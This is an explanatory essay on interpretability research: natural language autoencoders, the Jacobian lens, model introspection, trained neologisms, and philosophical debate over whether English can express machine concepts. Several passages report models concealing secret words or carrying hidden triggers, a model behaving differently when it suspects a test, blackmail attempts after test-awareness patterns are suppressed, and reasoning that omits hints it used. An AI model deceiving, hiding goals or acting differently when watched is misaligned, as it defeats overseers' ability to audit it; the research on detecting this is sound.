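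Not everything a verbaliser writes can be explained as a summary of the prompt, however. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) verbalised activations that no prompt had produced. They took analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man" and gave the result to the verbaliser. Across about 30,000 combinations and four models, between 80 and 87 per cent of the texts named the missing fourth word, and hardly any mentioned the subtracted one. The result held when they kept only the analogies in which the activation for the third word, here "woman", never produced the answer on its own.

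Blasi Núñez and colleagues also studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's and turned the difference into text. For most of these models, the resulting text included the secret word, even at positions before the user's message, where there was no user prompt to summarise.

Summarising still caused problems on a harder task, which was to work out what kind of harmful advice a model had learned to give. The texts tended to open with labels for genre and format, such as "blog-style article tone", and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing. An AI auditor that used the texts earned an average grade of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 1.80 for an auditor that could only question the models. Two other methods of reading activations earned 3.18 and 3.55.

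### A text can identify an activation without explaining it

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which reconstruction depended little on what the autoencoder's statements meant to a human reader. The researchers began training one autoencoder with implausible statements, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. After the main training, it rebuilt activations nearly as well as an autoencoder with a normal start, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The two halves of an autoencoder can evidently use a statement about dogs as a code for something else. Even with the normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during training. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and the researchers leave open whether the result holds for larger ones.

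Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score has the same weakness when the text makes sense. Suppose a verbaliser describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that its purpose is to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the part about "sorry" alone. If someone replaces the part about bad news with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only as far as the new words shift the rebuilt activation, regardless of whether the stated purpose is true.

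Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this kind of substitution on a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. In each comparison of two texts, the winner was the one from which the reconstructor produced an activation closer to the real one. The verbaliser's text for a conversation won all 320 comparisons with texts for other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in the text, such as changing its subject from trademark law to copyright law. The original won only 60.2 per cent of comparisons with these altered texts, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

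That figure comes from only 35 conversations, and its margin of error includes 50 per cent. The distance measurements are more informative. Altering a claim increased the rebuilt activation's angular error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase, which might change four words and leave every claim true, increased it by an average of 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor therefore responded more to a true text in different words than to a false one in nearly the same words. Denamganaï tested only claims about the conversation, not claims about the model's own processing.

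The same study found no sign of a private code. When an outside model paraphrased the texts, the rebuilt activation typically moved only about 2 per cent of the way towards the activation for a different conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing their texts, shuffling the snippets or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly. The preliminary training on summaries seems to keep these autoencoders using words in their ordinary sense, even though a code could also score well.

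Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up each case study with another method. They object more to Anthropic's publicity, because *Natural language autoencoders* presented the method as a way to turn Claude's thoughts into text. They also point out that independent checks are hardest to find in the cases the method is meant for, such as hidden goals. The experiments on test awareness show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and normal use. The method's texts describe it as a belief about being tested, but it could be a response to artificial-looking prompts.

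One proposed remedy is to separate the parts of a text that identify an activation from the parts that make claims about its role, and to treat those claims as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. A researcher can test such a claim on the model of the rhyme experiment, by editing it, rebuilding the activation, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the edited claim predicts.

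### Words the model is ready to use

Instead of writing sentences, Anthropic's other method looks for patterns in a model's activations that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The tool is called the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table that records how each output of a function responds to a small change in each input.

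For an activation h in a middle layer, they calculate how a small change in h would alter the activations in the final layer, at the same position and at all later ones. The answer depends on the prompt, so they average it over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying J by h estimates what the activation tends to contribute to the final layer. The model's own last step, a table of weights W, then turns this into a score for every word in its vocabulary:

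word scores = W × norm(J × h),

where norm rescales the numbers as the model itself would. The words with the highest scores are the lens's reading of the activation.

Averaging across prompts separates patterns that generally raise a word's score from patterns that raise it in only one context. Suppose that strengthening one internal pattern raises the score for "spider" by 3 in a prompt about webs, 1 in a prompt about Halloween and 2 in a prompt about gardens. Its average effect is 2, so the lens links it to "spider". Strengthening another pattern raises the score by 6 in the prompt about webs but lowers it by 3 in each of the others. Its average effect is 0, so the lens does not link it to "spider".

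Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few of these word patterns the J-space. The words in the J-space often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In examples from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), "ERROR" appears when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out. When Claude copies a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down, the lens shows "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

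To test whether the patterns influence the answer or only accompany it, the researchers swapped one for another. When Claude is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it normally answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" before the answer appears. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so several processes must have been using the same pattern. In these cases a single English word accurately but only partly explains what the model did.

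### Removing the J-space

Anthropic estimates that the J-space contains a few dozen concepts at any moment and makes up under 10 per cent of Claude's internal activity. To see what the rest can do, the researchers removed only the most active word patterns at every position in a text.

Claude could still write fluently, judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before, but its performance on problems that required several steps of reasoning fell to almost nothing. It was also worse at summarising and writing rhyming poetry than a much smaller model with nothing removed. Any kind of damage may impair performance more on difficult tasks than on easy ones, so the swaps, which change one concept and leave the rest in place, are more specific evidence of what the J-space does.

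One experiment shows that Claude can use the same knowledge both inside and outside the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

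Claude must therefore have used some other record of the language to continue the passage, and it did not draw on that record when it answered the question about the language. Claude's account of how it does mental addition may likewise not draw on the process it uses to add, though this experiment did not test that.

English can describe some of the activity outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues mention that models keep track of a word's part of speech and the number of characters in a line, which people can easily name. A model may use this information constantly without being disposed to mention it. The lens in its basic form also covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The nine-tenths of activity outside the J-space is therefore not a measure of how much words cannot describe.

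The researchers compare the J-space to the brain's "global workspace", a small shared system that, according to one theory in neuroscience, makes people aware of information by broadcasting it to the rest of the brain. In parts of Claude's network, about a hundred times as many components can read from or write to a J-space pattern as to an ordinary one, which is consistent with broadcasting. But the brain's workspace relies on signals that loop back, while a language model broadcasts within a single pass through its layers. It is also unclear whether concepts compete for a place in the J-space as sharply as they would in the brain under this theory. Anthropic does not claim to have shown that Claude feels anything.

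The lens has already helped with the problem of models suspecting that they are being tested. In another version of the blackmail test, the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word, and the model never attempted blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes did. Šekrst and Geld ask for this sort of intervention, which shows that the patterns affect behaviour. The result is evidence for the single words that the lens produces, but not for the longer accounts that a verbaliser writes.

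### Asking a model about itself

A simpler approach is to ask the model what is going on inside it. Anthropic's researchers told Claude that they might have inserted a thought into its processing and asked what it noticed. When they added the pattern for "lightning", Claude reported a thought about lightning, and it did the same for many other concepts. They also asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before Claude answered, and when they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

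These experiments show that the J-space causes the reports. It is harder to show that Claude observes its own state, because the lens selects patterns because they make Claude more likely to use a particular word. Adding the pattern for "lightning" should therefore make "lightning" a more likely answer to many questions, including one about inserted thoughts. Testing whether Claude observes its state or is only more likely to say the word requires trials with no insertion and questions whose correct answer is not the inserted word.

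Šekrst and Geld draw on earlier work by Šekrst to set a stricter standard. A report about an internal state counts as evidence only if the state caused the report and the report is also about that state. They point out that language models learn to talk about themselves during training, so a model can use the words for describing itself without having examined anything. The verbaliser also learned its vocabulary in training, from summaries that another model had written.

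Experiments on people suggest that introspection can be partly accurate. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, secretly switched the pictures in some trials, and asked them to explain their choice. Many people did not notice the switch and explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. A 2021 study by Rebouillat and colleagues found that people's reports in such situations depend on both internal evidence and the misleading feedback, which has more influence when the evidence is weak.

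The psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who defended verbal reports, distinguished reporting what one has in mind from explaining why one did something, which requires further inference. Claude is reporting what it has in mind when it names a sport or an inserted word, but it is attempting an explanation when it describes how it adds. The reasoning that models write out before answering is also an incomplete record, since they sometimes act on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

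Researchers can also train models to give better answers about internal states. Blasi Núñez and colleagues report that Li and colleagues taught models to explain their own computations in 2025, and that researchers still debate how much such methods reveal beyond what is in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained versions of Opus 4.6 to answer questions about single activations, such as which language a text is in. The training data came from conversations with a known instruction, so the researchers knew the right answers.

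Versions first trained to verbalise activations did better than those that were not, but further autoencoder training did not steadily improve them. Training the model first to reproduce up to 50 of the preceding tokens instead took less compute and often worked as well. Simple changes in the wording of a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10 per cent. One version gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about an activation from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks.

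Training of this kind needs questions whose answers people already know. It can teach a model to report the language of a text, but the training data can't contain the right description of something nobody has identified. Autoencoders don't have this restriction, which is the main reason to use them despite their errors. It is hard to imagine what question would have led the researchers to discover that Opus 4.6 was treating an English speaker as Russian.

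### What may be missing from a fluent text

These methods have been most convincing where the content already had an English name, such as "rabbit", "spider" or "Russian". The researchers could recognise such content, change it and predict what would happen. The Jacobian lens can return only words in the model's vocabulary. A verbaliser is more flexible because it can combine words into new descriptions, but it too learned to write from summaries of ordinary text.

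A verbaliser's training and the penalty on its style make it write fluent English about any activation. The Frogger generator likewise produced a sentence for every move, whatever the cause. The existence of a text is therefore no evidence of how much of the activation people could express in words.

A high reconstruction score does not settle the matter either, because a small pattern can be important. For example, an activation might contain two unrelated numbers, one always 3 or −3 and the other always 1 or −1, both averaging zero. A text that conveys the larger number perfectly and leaves out the smaller one has a squared error of 1, compared with 9 + 1 = 10 for guessing the average, so it scores 0.9. If the smaller number decides whether the model approves a loan, the text leaves out what the applicant wants to know. Claude's several-step reasoning depends on the J-space, which is a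 small part of its activity, so the missing 20 to 40 per cent of variance may also be important.

Even a perfect score would not prove that the text described everything in the internal state, because the reconstructor can add information that the text leaves out. If a text mentions a recipe, the reconstructor can fill in the patterns that usually accompany recipes, including ones that nobody has named or noticed. These patterns raise the score even though the text does not describe them.

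Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that some information in activations may be "unverbalizable". In their example, a model secretly trained to misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger may be unable to express what the trigger is, even though other methods can detect it. They call this concern speculative and did not find that it hindered their audits.

Low scores and missing information can also have causes other than the limits of language. The autoencoders read only one layer and write short texts, and their scores were still rising slowly with more training. When Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the texts could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, neither longer training nor better autoencoders helped. They think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, in which case the verbaliser had little to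 express.

To find something that English cannot yet express, researchers would have to look at what the reconstruction leaves out. They could subtract the rebuilt activation from the original, change the remainder, and see whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the remainder contains something that affects its behavior but was lost in the translation into English and back.

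## Whether human language can express every machine concept

Researchers might find a pattern in a model's activations that affects its behaviour but that no English text about the model conveys. Perhaps nobody has found the right combination of existing words, or perhaps people need a new word. Or perhaps the model draws a distinction for which people have no concept, in which case even a new word wouldn't help.

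### The case for existing words

People often describe unfamiliar things by combining familiar words, such as by calling a zebra a striped horse. One can argue that this also works for machine concepts, because a concept that a system uses must make some difference to what the system computes or does, and researchers can state any such difference, using mathematics if necessary. If everyone who understands the parts of a description and how they fit together also understands the whole, people need better methods of translation but no new vocabulary.

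*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* argues for new words on practical grounds. It accepts that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps in a long and cumbersome way. But without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". The paper also explains the Dutch word *gezelligheid* as warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in a social setting. That explanation may not capture the word's full meaning, but it gives an English reader a rough idea that examples can refine.

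The argument's weakest step is from understanding the parts to understanding the whole. "The activations, multiplied by these 16,384 numbers and added up, come to more than 2" contains only familiar words and school arithmetic. It may identify a chess concept exactly, yet a grandmaster would learn nothing about chess from it. A defender of existing words can answer that a better description may exist, but somebody still has to find it for each concept. Existing words may therefore be enough to state every machine concept but not to make every one understandable.

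### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Philosophers had asked a similar question about people. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the idea that different cultures or periods organise experience through conceptual schemes, or systems of categories, that do not translate into one another. He identified a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into each other. A different scheme would then be a language that we cannot translate. Translation would fail completely if no significant range of its sentences could be put into English, and partially if only some could.

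Davidson argued that the idea of a language that we couldn't translate at all makes no sense. To recognise an activity as speech, an observer has to attribute detailed beliefs and intentions to the speaker, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without translating the speaker's words. Any evidence that we can't translate an activity at all is therefore also evidence that it isn't speech.

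One reply that Davidson considered is that we might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asked how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. The Saturnian might tell us so, but we would then have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. Davidson also noticed that writers who claim that conceptual schemes differ profoundly explain their examples in ordinary language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, used English to convey the meaning of the Hopi sentences that he thought English could not match.

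*Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011) explains that Davidson also rejected partial failure. His argument against it is different and depends on his theory of interpretation, which Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) summarises. Nobody can work out what a speaker means without also working out what the speaker believes, and an interpreter has to assume that most of those beliefs are true and resemble the interpreter's own. Given this assumed agreement, an odd remark can have two explanations. Someone who calls a whale a fish may have an unusual concept of fish or a false belief about whales, and the evidence may not favour either.

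Neither argument applies easily to neural networks. Researchers can show that an activation changes a chess program's moves without recognising the activation as speech. They could accept that AlphaZero has no language by Davidson's standard and still maintain that it uses a concept English lacks. Chatbots write English, so complete failure of translation is not in question for them.

His point about partial failure is more useful. When a chess program gives up its queen to expose the enemy king, it may be using a concept that people lack, or it may just give more weight to an exposed king than they do. In the second case, familiar words are enough to explain the move. Researchers could test this by telling a strong player to weigh king exposure as the program does, then checking whether the player finds the program's moves in new positions. If the player can't find them, the explanation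 in familiar words is incomplete.

Davidson also accepted that relativity theory gave physicists a new idea of simultaneity, and that what is easy to say in one language may be hard to say in another. His argument, if it succeeds, rules out concepts that nobody could ever explain in our language, but it still allows for concepts that take a long explanation, after which a new word would save a great deal of time.

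### Training a model on a new word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* argues for new words, or neologisms, on the assumption, which it does not prove, that human and machine concepts differ. People who want to understand or control a machine therefore need a way to refer to its concepts. Existing words are risky for this because they already have human meanings. A researcher who finds an activation that tracks whether a film review is positive, and calls it "sentiment", may overlook the cases in which it does something else. A new word reminds the researcher that the concept is unfamiliar. It can also be combined with ordinary words, provided it is neither too narrow nor too broad. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too narrow to be useful, and "thing" is too broad.

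An obvious objection is that people can name something without understanding it. The paper acknowledges this but describes naming as a first step, which works best for concepts just beyond what people already know.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested new words on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. A language model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer processes it. The researchers added one word to the vocabulary and initially gave it the embedding of an unrelated existing word. They then trained only that embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

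Call the new word "zib". Each training prompt consists of a question followed by "Give me a zib answer", together with a response that shows the intended concept. If e is the embedding of "zib", the simplest form of training looks for the e that minimises the average of

−log p(intended response | question and request, e).

Here p is the probability the model gives to the intended response. The researchers got better results by also rewarding a higher probability for this response than for the model's usual one. Since only e changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the prompt doesn't contain "zib".

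Researchers trained words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. A stronger model produced the training examples by following English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". The researchers trained each word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions.

### Asking the model for a definition

Gemma's training data contained no descriptions of the new words, but the model could often give some description of them. The researchers asked it for synonyms and gave it a 12-question questionnaire. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the questionnaire answers into a single instruction. When the researchers asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

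A model can make up a definition, so Hewitt and colleagues put each definition back into the prompt in place of the new word. They then measured how much of the intended change it produced:

share of gap closed = (score with definition − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score).

Gemma's usual responses, for example, averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. One synonym Gemma gave for this word was "statement". When the researchers asked for "a statement answer", the average fell to 7.0 sentences, which closed 86 per cent of the gap between the two averages, as (7.0 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) = 0.86.

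| Concept | New word | Instruction made from the questionnaire | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

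A share above 100 per cent means the responses went beyond the training examples. The new words worked well except for long answers, and the longer definitions worked almost as well on average. The researchers also trained words for five more specific themes, such as references to islands and other places. For four of them, the new word did about as well as an English description of the theme.

English can easily express the concept behind the "like" exception, since the researchers had produced the training examples with a plain English instruction to use "like" as much as possible. Yet Gemma's definition recovered less than a third of the effect. It mentioned fillers such as "like", but it also specified a solitary, awkward tone and isolated thoughts. The embedding had started as that of the word "single", which may explain the solitude and isolation. The synonyms for the flattery word,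 which had the same starting point, included "unique" and "unrivaled", so a definition may partly describe the word from which training started.

The definition for wrong answers has the opposite problem. It scored 127 per cent, but it was an instruction to reply with a random word, a string of characters or a refusal. A judge will mark such replies as wrong, although they have little in common with a confident answer that gets a date wrong. Putting a definition back into the prompt tests whether it has a similar effect on the score, and two different concepts can affect the score in similar ways.

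The questionnaire may also overstate how well Gemma describes its new words, because Gemma's answers can display a behaviour as well as describe it. The flattery word, for example, may make Gemma flatter the questioner. For "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected how often Gemma used the word. Some of the definitions could therefore come from Gemini's observations of Gemma's answers rather than from Gemma's own descriptions.

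### What "lack" means to a language model

In an early experiment, the researchers prompted Gemma for ten synonyms of the word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. Its response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "no", "absence" and "lack". None of this mentions length. Yet when the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4.

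Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because models treat it as a request for brevity and people would not. The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that "lack" describes the trained word better than "single-sentence" does. Asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone.

That comparison is an informal remark about tone, and the post gives no measurement for it. Measured by number of sentences, "lack" closed 65 per cent of the gap, less than two of Gemma's other suggestions, "assertion" (71 per cent) and "statement" (86 per cent). But not just any unexpected word would have produced the effect, since "record", which Gemma also suggested, left the average almost unchanged at 42.8 sentences.

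People who have seen the tiramisu recipe can easily make sense of "lack", because the answer lacks everything except the essentials. They can also describe the style without the word, as clipped fragments with no explanation. English already has the concept, and the surprise is that the models respond to a familiar word in this way.

### Using a word without understanding it

Someone who types "lack" to get a short answer can predict what the model will do, but does not know what inside the model connects the word to brevity. Similarly, people use light switches without knowing anything about wiring.

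The earlier paper on existing vocabulary also tried to learn something from a machine concept. The researchers had a Gemma model score its own responses, and trained a new word on the difference between those it scored highest and lowest. They then asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, and for one "extremely not" good. Gemma responded to the first request with an effusive recipe and refused the second on the grounds that cooking with hazardous ingredients is dangerous. On average, it scored the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2.

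People learned by reading the responses that Gemma tends to give its own refusals low scores. The new word helped them find this fact, but they could state it in ordinary English without the word.

In a harder case from the October 2025 experiments, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for responses that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than its own reference answer. This definition is exact, but it gives a person little idea of what such responses look like. Gemma produced one 66.7 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the new word, and 28.1 per cent of the time when it contained five examples instead. Combining the word with words for "short" and "containing numbers" also worked better than examples, scoring 0.48 against 0.39 on a measure that averages success on all three. Examples worked better, however, for short answers alone.

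The trained word evidently gave Gemma something that it could not learn from five examples. An experimenter could test whether people can learn it by showing them pairs of responses, telling them which one Gemini assigns a higher probability, and then testing them on new pairs. If they learned to choose correctly and could explain how, existing words would be enough. If they chose correctly but could not explain how, a new word would be useful to them. If practice did not help, the word would remain a way of controlling the model.

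The result would also depend on the learner. In a separate test on five of the simple concepts, the researchers used ten examples in the prompt to explain a new word to three models. Gemma closed 46 per cent of the gap on average, while the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 86 and 96 per cent.

### Distinctions with no human equivalent

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. The term excludes ideas that people were merely unlikely to think of, as well as new combinations of familiar ideas, such as a mermaid, which anyone who knows about people and fish can understand.

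They define M as all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H as the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The rest of M is xeno. This H is narrower than the one in the earlier picture of two overlapping sets because it excludes human concepts that the model lacks.

Part of their argument is mathematical. Every description is a finite string of symbols, and one can number all such strings 1, 2, 3 and so on. A property of a model's internal states amounts to the set of states that have it. If there are infinitely many possible states, Georg Cantor's theorem implies that nobody can number all the sets of them, so some properties have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, so one could in principle describe every property by listing the states that have it, but most lists would be far too long to use.

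This argument covers all possible properties, and Pierucci and colleagues admit that most of them mean nothing to the model. Any property that a real network computes can be described, because the network's weights are a finite description of its computation. For example, "the states in which this part of the network outputs a positive number" describes one such property exactly. As with the earlier counting of loan rules, the existence of countless indescribable properties does not show that training produces one.

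Neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, and training favours whatever improves their performance, whether or not people have a concept for it. Robin Hill makes a similar point in Communications of the ACM, asking why anyone would expect a dog classifier to rely on a wet nose, ears and fur. Scholars once explained personality by blood, phlegm and two kinds of bile, and nobody would expect to find those in a network. These are good reasons not to assume that human and machine concepts match, but a mismatch may only mean that people haven't learned the machine's concept yet.

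According to Pierucci and colleagues, researchers with complete access to a model could identify a pattern and still be unable to interpret it. They might know where the pattern is, what activates it and what happens when they change it, but not be able to say what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end but does not, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "An overturned expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be tracking something more specific.

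All of Pierucci and colleagues' examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical, and their paper reports no experiment that found one. They attribute the steady discovery of familiar concepts to research methods, many of which require a human label at the outset. Researchers often judge the other methods by whether people can label the results. Pierucci and colleagues compare the absence of unfamiliar concepts in this research to Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen any aliens. A biased search weakens the inference that models contain only familiar concepts, but it is not evidence that they contain unfamiliar ones.

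To find candidates, researchers would look for a pattern that they can locate repeatedly, that has reproducible effects when they change it, and that available methods describe poorly or inconsistently. Gemma's word for frequent use of "like" shows why the last criterion is unreliable. Researchers can insert the word at will, and it has a strong effect. Gemma defines it poorly, even though a few words of English describe it perfectly. Before concluding that human language lacks a concept, researchers would have to rule out that the describer simply described it badly.

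The claim that "no adequate concept exists" also has two readings. It may mean that people do not have the concept yet, which is true of every scientific concept before someone discovers it. Or it may mean that people cannot form it, which only failed attempts to teach it could support. Pierucci and colleagues suggest the second reading when they present xeno-representations as a stronger possibility than ideas people can understand once they hear them. But they also say they do not aim to declare anything permanently unknowable, and they hope for partial translation and eventual understanding. This makes their position easier to defend and brings it close to the case for new words.

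It is also unclear what researchers would still be missing if they knew everything that activates a pattern and everything it affects. Hewitt and colleagues base their training method on a theory from linguistics that a word's meaning is defined by the contexts it appears in. On that view, someone who knew all of a pattern's contexts and effects would know its meaning, and the remaining obstacle would be the amount of information. The position of Pierucci and colleagues requires meaning to include something more, such as a link to concepts a person already has. They do not say how strong that link must be for a concept to count as adequate.

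### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described another obstacle to finding out what a foreign word refers to. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could refer to the rabbit or to a stage of the rabbit, which is the animal as it exists at one moment. Pointing cannot show which meaning is right, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of one.

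The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the local expression for "the same". The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* explains that one set of translations turns the question into "Is this the same rabbit as that?", while another makes it about whether two rabbit stages belong to the same series. Both translations fit the speaker's answers, and Quine concluded that nothing makes either uniquely correct. *Quine’s indeterminacies* (2013) traces this conclusion to his view that observable behaviour is the only evidence available to people who use a language.

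Researchers who study a network have more evidence than that, because they can inspect and change its activations. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, nevertheless sees Quine's problem in image classifiers. If every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, a classifier may learn to label snow "wolf". Demichelis concludes that such systems cannot be completely explained and that people will have to make do with partial interpretations.

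But the wolf example is easier to resolve than the rabbit example. Researchers can show the classifier a wolf on grass, or snow without a wolf, and see which it labels "wolf". They can't use photographs to test for rabbits and rabbit stages in the same way, because any photograph of a rabbit also shows a stage of one. Researchers who looked inside the network might find that it connects the rabbit in one frame of a video with the rabbit in the next, but a follower of Quine could describe this as a connection between stages.

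This remaining uncertainty does not support the idea of xeno-representations, which Pierucci and colleagues imagine as patterns that no translation fits. Quine's linguist has several translations that work equally well, and an engineer who has to predict what the network will do can use either "rabbit" or "rabbit stage". The same doubt arises between two English speakers, so it is no special obstacle to putting machine concepts into words.

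### Whether models' concepts are approaching human ones

How much this matters in practice depends on how many machine concepts have no human counterpart, and on whether that number grows as models improve. One optimistic view is that the gap will close by itself, because language models seem to have more and more in common with people. They once struggled to write a coherent paragraph and now write poems and computer programs.

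Two hypotheses suggest that people could understand most of the concepts that are useful to machines. The Platonic representation hypothesis, from Huh and colleagues, holds that as models become more capable, they approach a shared statistical picture of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, extends the idea to people. It holds that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful to any efficient learner, so people and machines should arrive at similar ones. For example, predicting how hard a gas will push on a piston takes only a few quantities, such as temperature and volume, rather than the position of every molecule.

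Researchers can test whether models converge by giving them the same items and comparing which ones each model represents as similar. Two models might both place "dog" near "wolf" and far from "canoe". According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that part of the apparent convergence depends on how it is measured. After they corrected the measurements for model size, the evidence for overall convergence became much weaker, but the models still had similar close neighbours for each item. Two models may both represent dogs as similar to wolves while arranging animals, vehicles and emotions quite differently.

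Even if models shared many concepts with one another, that would not show that they share them with people. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues, which found that text that seems meaningless to people can pass a concept from one model to another of the same family. "Lack" also worked on both Gemma and Gemini, though both come from Google and may have learned from similar data. The image classifiers that learned from apparently mislabelled dogs also relied on cues they had in common with one another but not with people.

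When language models do resemble people, their training data may be the reason. Hill finds it unsurprising that arithmetic on the numerical codes for words can lead from "king" to "queen", because the codes come from text that people wrote and so reproduce distinctions people had already made. The resemblance would then be only weak evidence that nature leads every learner towards the same concepts.

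AlphaZero is better evidence for natural abstractions, because it rediscovered many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. Pierucci and colleagues describe a learned map of odours that arranges molecules by how they smell to people and also predicts the responses of distantly related animals. But chess has the same rules for everyone, and animals need to smell many of the same things, so these cases do not show that a model trained to design computer chips or trade shares would also learn concepts people know.

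Models' concepts may also become more like human ones at first and less like them later. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* predicts that superhuman systems will widen the gap because they will do things that people do not know how to do. That does not necessarily follow, since a system may win through deeper calculation alone, and people can learn new concepts from it. The paper's other example is that people cannot reason about images altered to fool a classifier. This is stronger evidence of a lasting difference, except where an image only exploits weaknesses specific to one network.

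Whether human language can express a system's concepts may depend more on what its training rewards than on its size. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who first taught programs to communicate in human language and then rewarded them only for succeeding at a shared task. The programs' messages stayed useful to them but drifted from ordinary language unless the researchers also rewarded normal grammar and meaning. Ohmer and colleagues found that the way programs communicated also changed how they represented what they saw, strengthening their representations of the attributes that their messages distinguished. These were small systems in artificial games, but developers of large language models also train them first on human text and then on success at tasks.

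A direct test would compare models of different sizes trained on the same data, then repeat the comparison with more training on tasks. In each model, researchers would select patterns by their effect on behaviour, without first deciding what they should mean, and train a new word for each one. They would then measure how much of that word's effect the best English description could reproduce, and whether people could learn to recognise the concept after a fixed amount of practice. Gemma's averages of 92 per cent for the new words and 83 per cent for their definitions cannot serve as a starting point, because all seven of those concepts began as instructions in English.
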